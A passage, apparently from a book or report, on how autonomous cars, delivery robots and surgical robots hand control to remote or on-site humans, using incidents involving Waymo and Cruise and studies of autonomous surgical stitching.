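Averages can hide the delays that occur when many cars need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and cars blocked streets while they waited. If 500 cars called 20 workers at the same moment and each call took 30 seconds, the last cars would wait 12.5 minutes for an answer.

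Waymo said afterwards that it would give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively. Having the cars request human help less often during a power cut is better than hiring enough staff for the busiest hour of the year, provided that the cars can safely cross a junction where the traffic lights are out.

A remote worker can also give the wrong answer. In January 2024, a worker in San Francisco told a Waymo car to go at a red light. The car began to cross, and an approaching moped rider fell while trying to avoid it. The car controlled its own steering, but this did not help because it followed the worker's wrong instruction. A car that detects a red light should reject such an instruction or request a second opinion.

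The fallback can also cause harm. In October 2023 another driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which also hit her and stopped. The taxi misclassified the collision as a side impact and began to pull over, its standard response, dragging her about 6 metres while she was trapped underneath. No remote worker caused this injury. It happened because the taxi moved to a "safer" place without an accurate estimate of its own state. A rule that it stay still after any collision until a person had checked would have prevented the dragging. Walford notes that GM wound down Cruise in late 2024 after an incident involving one of its vehicles.

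Remote driving is the riskier kind of help. Tesla told Senator Markey that its remote staff may drive a taxi at low speed as a last resort. The low speed limits the damage a delay can do, and a car that loses the link can stop within a few metres. The German company Vay goes further and has trained staff remotely drive its hire cars to customers through city streets. Those staff drive the whole way, so Vay's experience provides little evidence about how well people take over when a machine calls them back.

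A remote person drove Coco's early small delivery robots along the pavement, while Starship's mostly drive themselves and call for help. Either kind can wait on a wide pavement but not in the middle of a road crossing, so a robot that needs help should call before it leaves the kerb.

Companies seldom publish how often their vehicles request remote assistance, how long they wait for it and how often the answer is wrong. Without those numbers, outsiders can judge the design of the assistance but not its performance.

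### Surgical robots

Most surgical robots leave the surgeon in control throughout. A 2024 review in *npj Digital Medicine* examined 49 surgical robots that US regulators cleared between 2015 and 2023. It classed 86% of them at the lowest level of autonomy, at which the robot assists but the surgeon performs the task. Only 6% could propose a plan and carry it out under supervision.

In hospitals, robots tend to carry out steps that can be stopped cleanly. ROBODOC mills bone that the surgeon has clamped in place, and its cutter can lift away. The AquaBeam robot removes prostate tissue with a water jet along a path that the surgeon has drawn on an ultrasound image. The jet runs only while the surgeon presses a foot pedal. The CyberKnife, which treats tumours with radiation, follows the patient's breathing and can switch off its beam.

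Soft tissue is harder, because it moves and bleeds. In 2022 researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that their Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot had stitched together the cut ends of the intestine in four live pigs. The robot proposed where to put the stitches, a person approved the plan, and the robot sewed while people stood ready to correct it. In 2025 another Johns Hopkins team reported a robot that clipped and cut the vessels of eight pig gallbladders without human help. It succeeded every time and corrected its own mistakes. But the organs were outside the body, so they did not bleed or move with breathing, and nobody had to take over during an emergency.

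The time budget in a living patient can be very short. If a cut artery loses 5 millilitres of blood a second, a surgeon who takes over in 3 seconds has 15 millilitres to clear away. After 30 seconds there are 150 millilitres, and the surgeon can probably no longer see the vessel. The time required therefore grows while the operator is responding, whereas in most driving examples only the time budget shrinks.

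At many points in an operation, the robot also has no neutral state to stop in. A half-finished stitch is one example, like the grip on tissue described earlier. If the robot stops with the needle in the bowel wall, any movement of the bowel pulls on the needle, and the surgeon has to work out the needle's angle and the tension on the thread before moving either.

A designer can reduce this difficulty by choosing when the robot hands back control. Between stitches, the needle is out of the tissue and the thread is slack, so a surgeon can take over without having to correct a movement in progress. A robot with low confidence in its next stitch should therefore call the surgeon before starting it. If a problem arises mid-stitch, the surgeon needs to be watching already, with hands at the controls.

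So far, researchers and hospitals have used these robots with the surgeon monitoring every automated step. There is no real test on record in which the surgeon was free to do something else. Bone milling would be the most plausible procedure to try first, because the cutter can withdraw and the patient can wait for a minute. When clipping an artery, the robot would have to be able to stop bleeding on its own before the surgeon could turn to other work, and such a robot would have little need to call the surgeon back.
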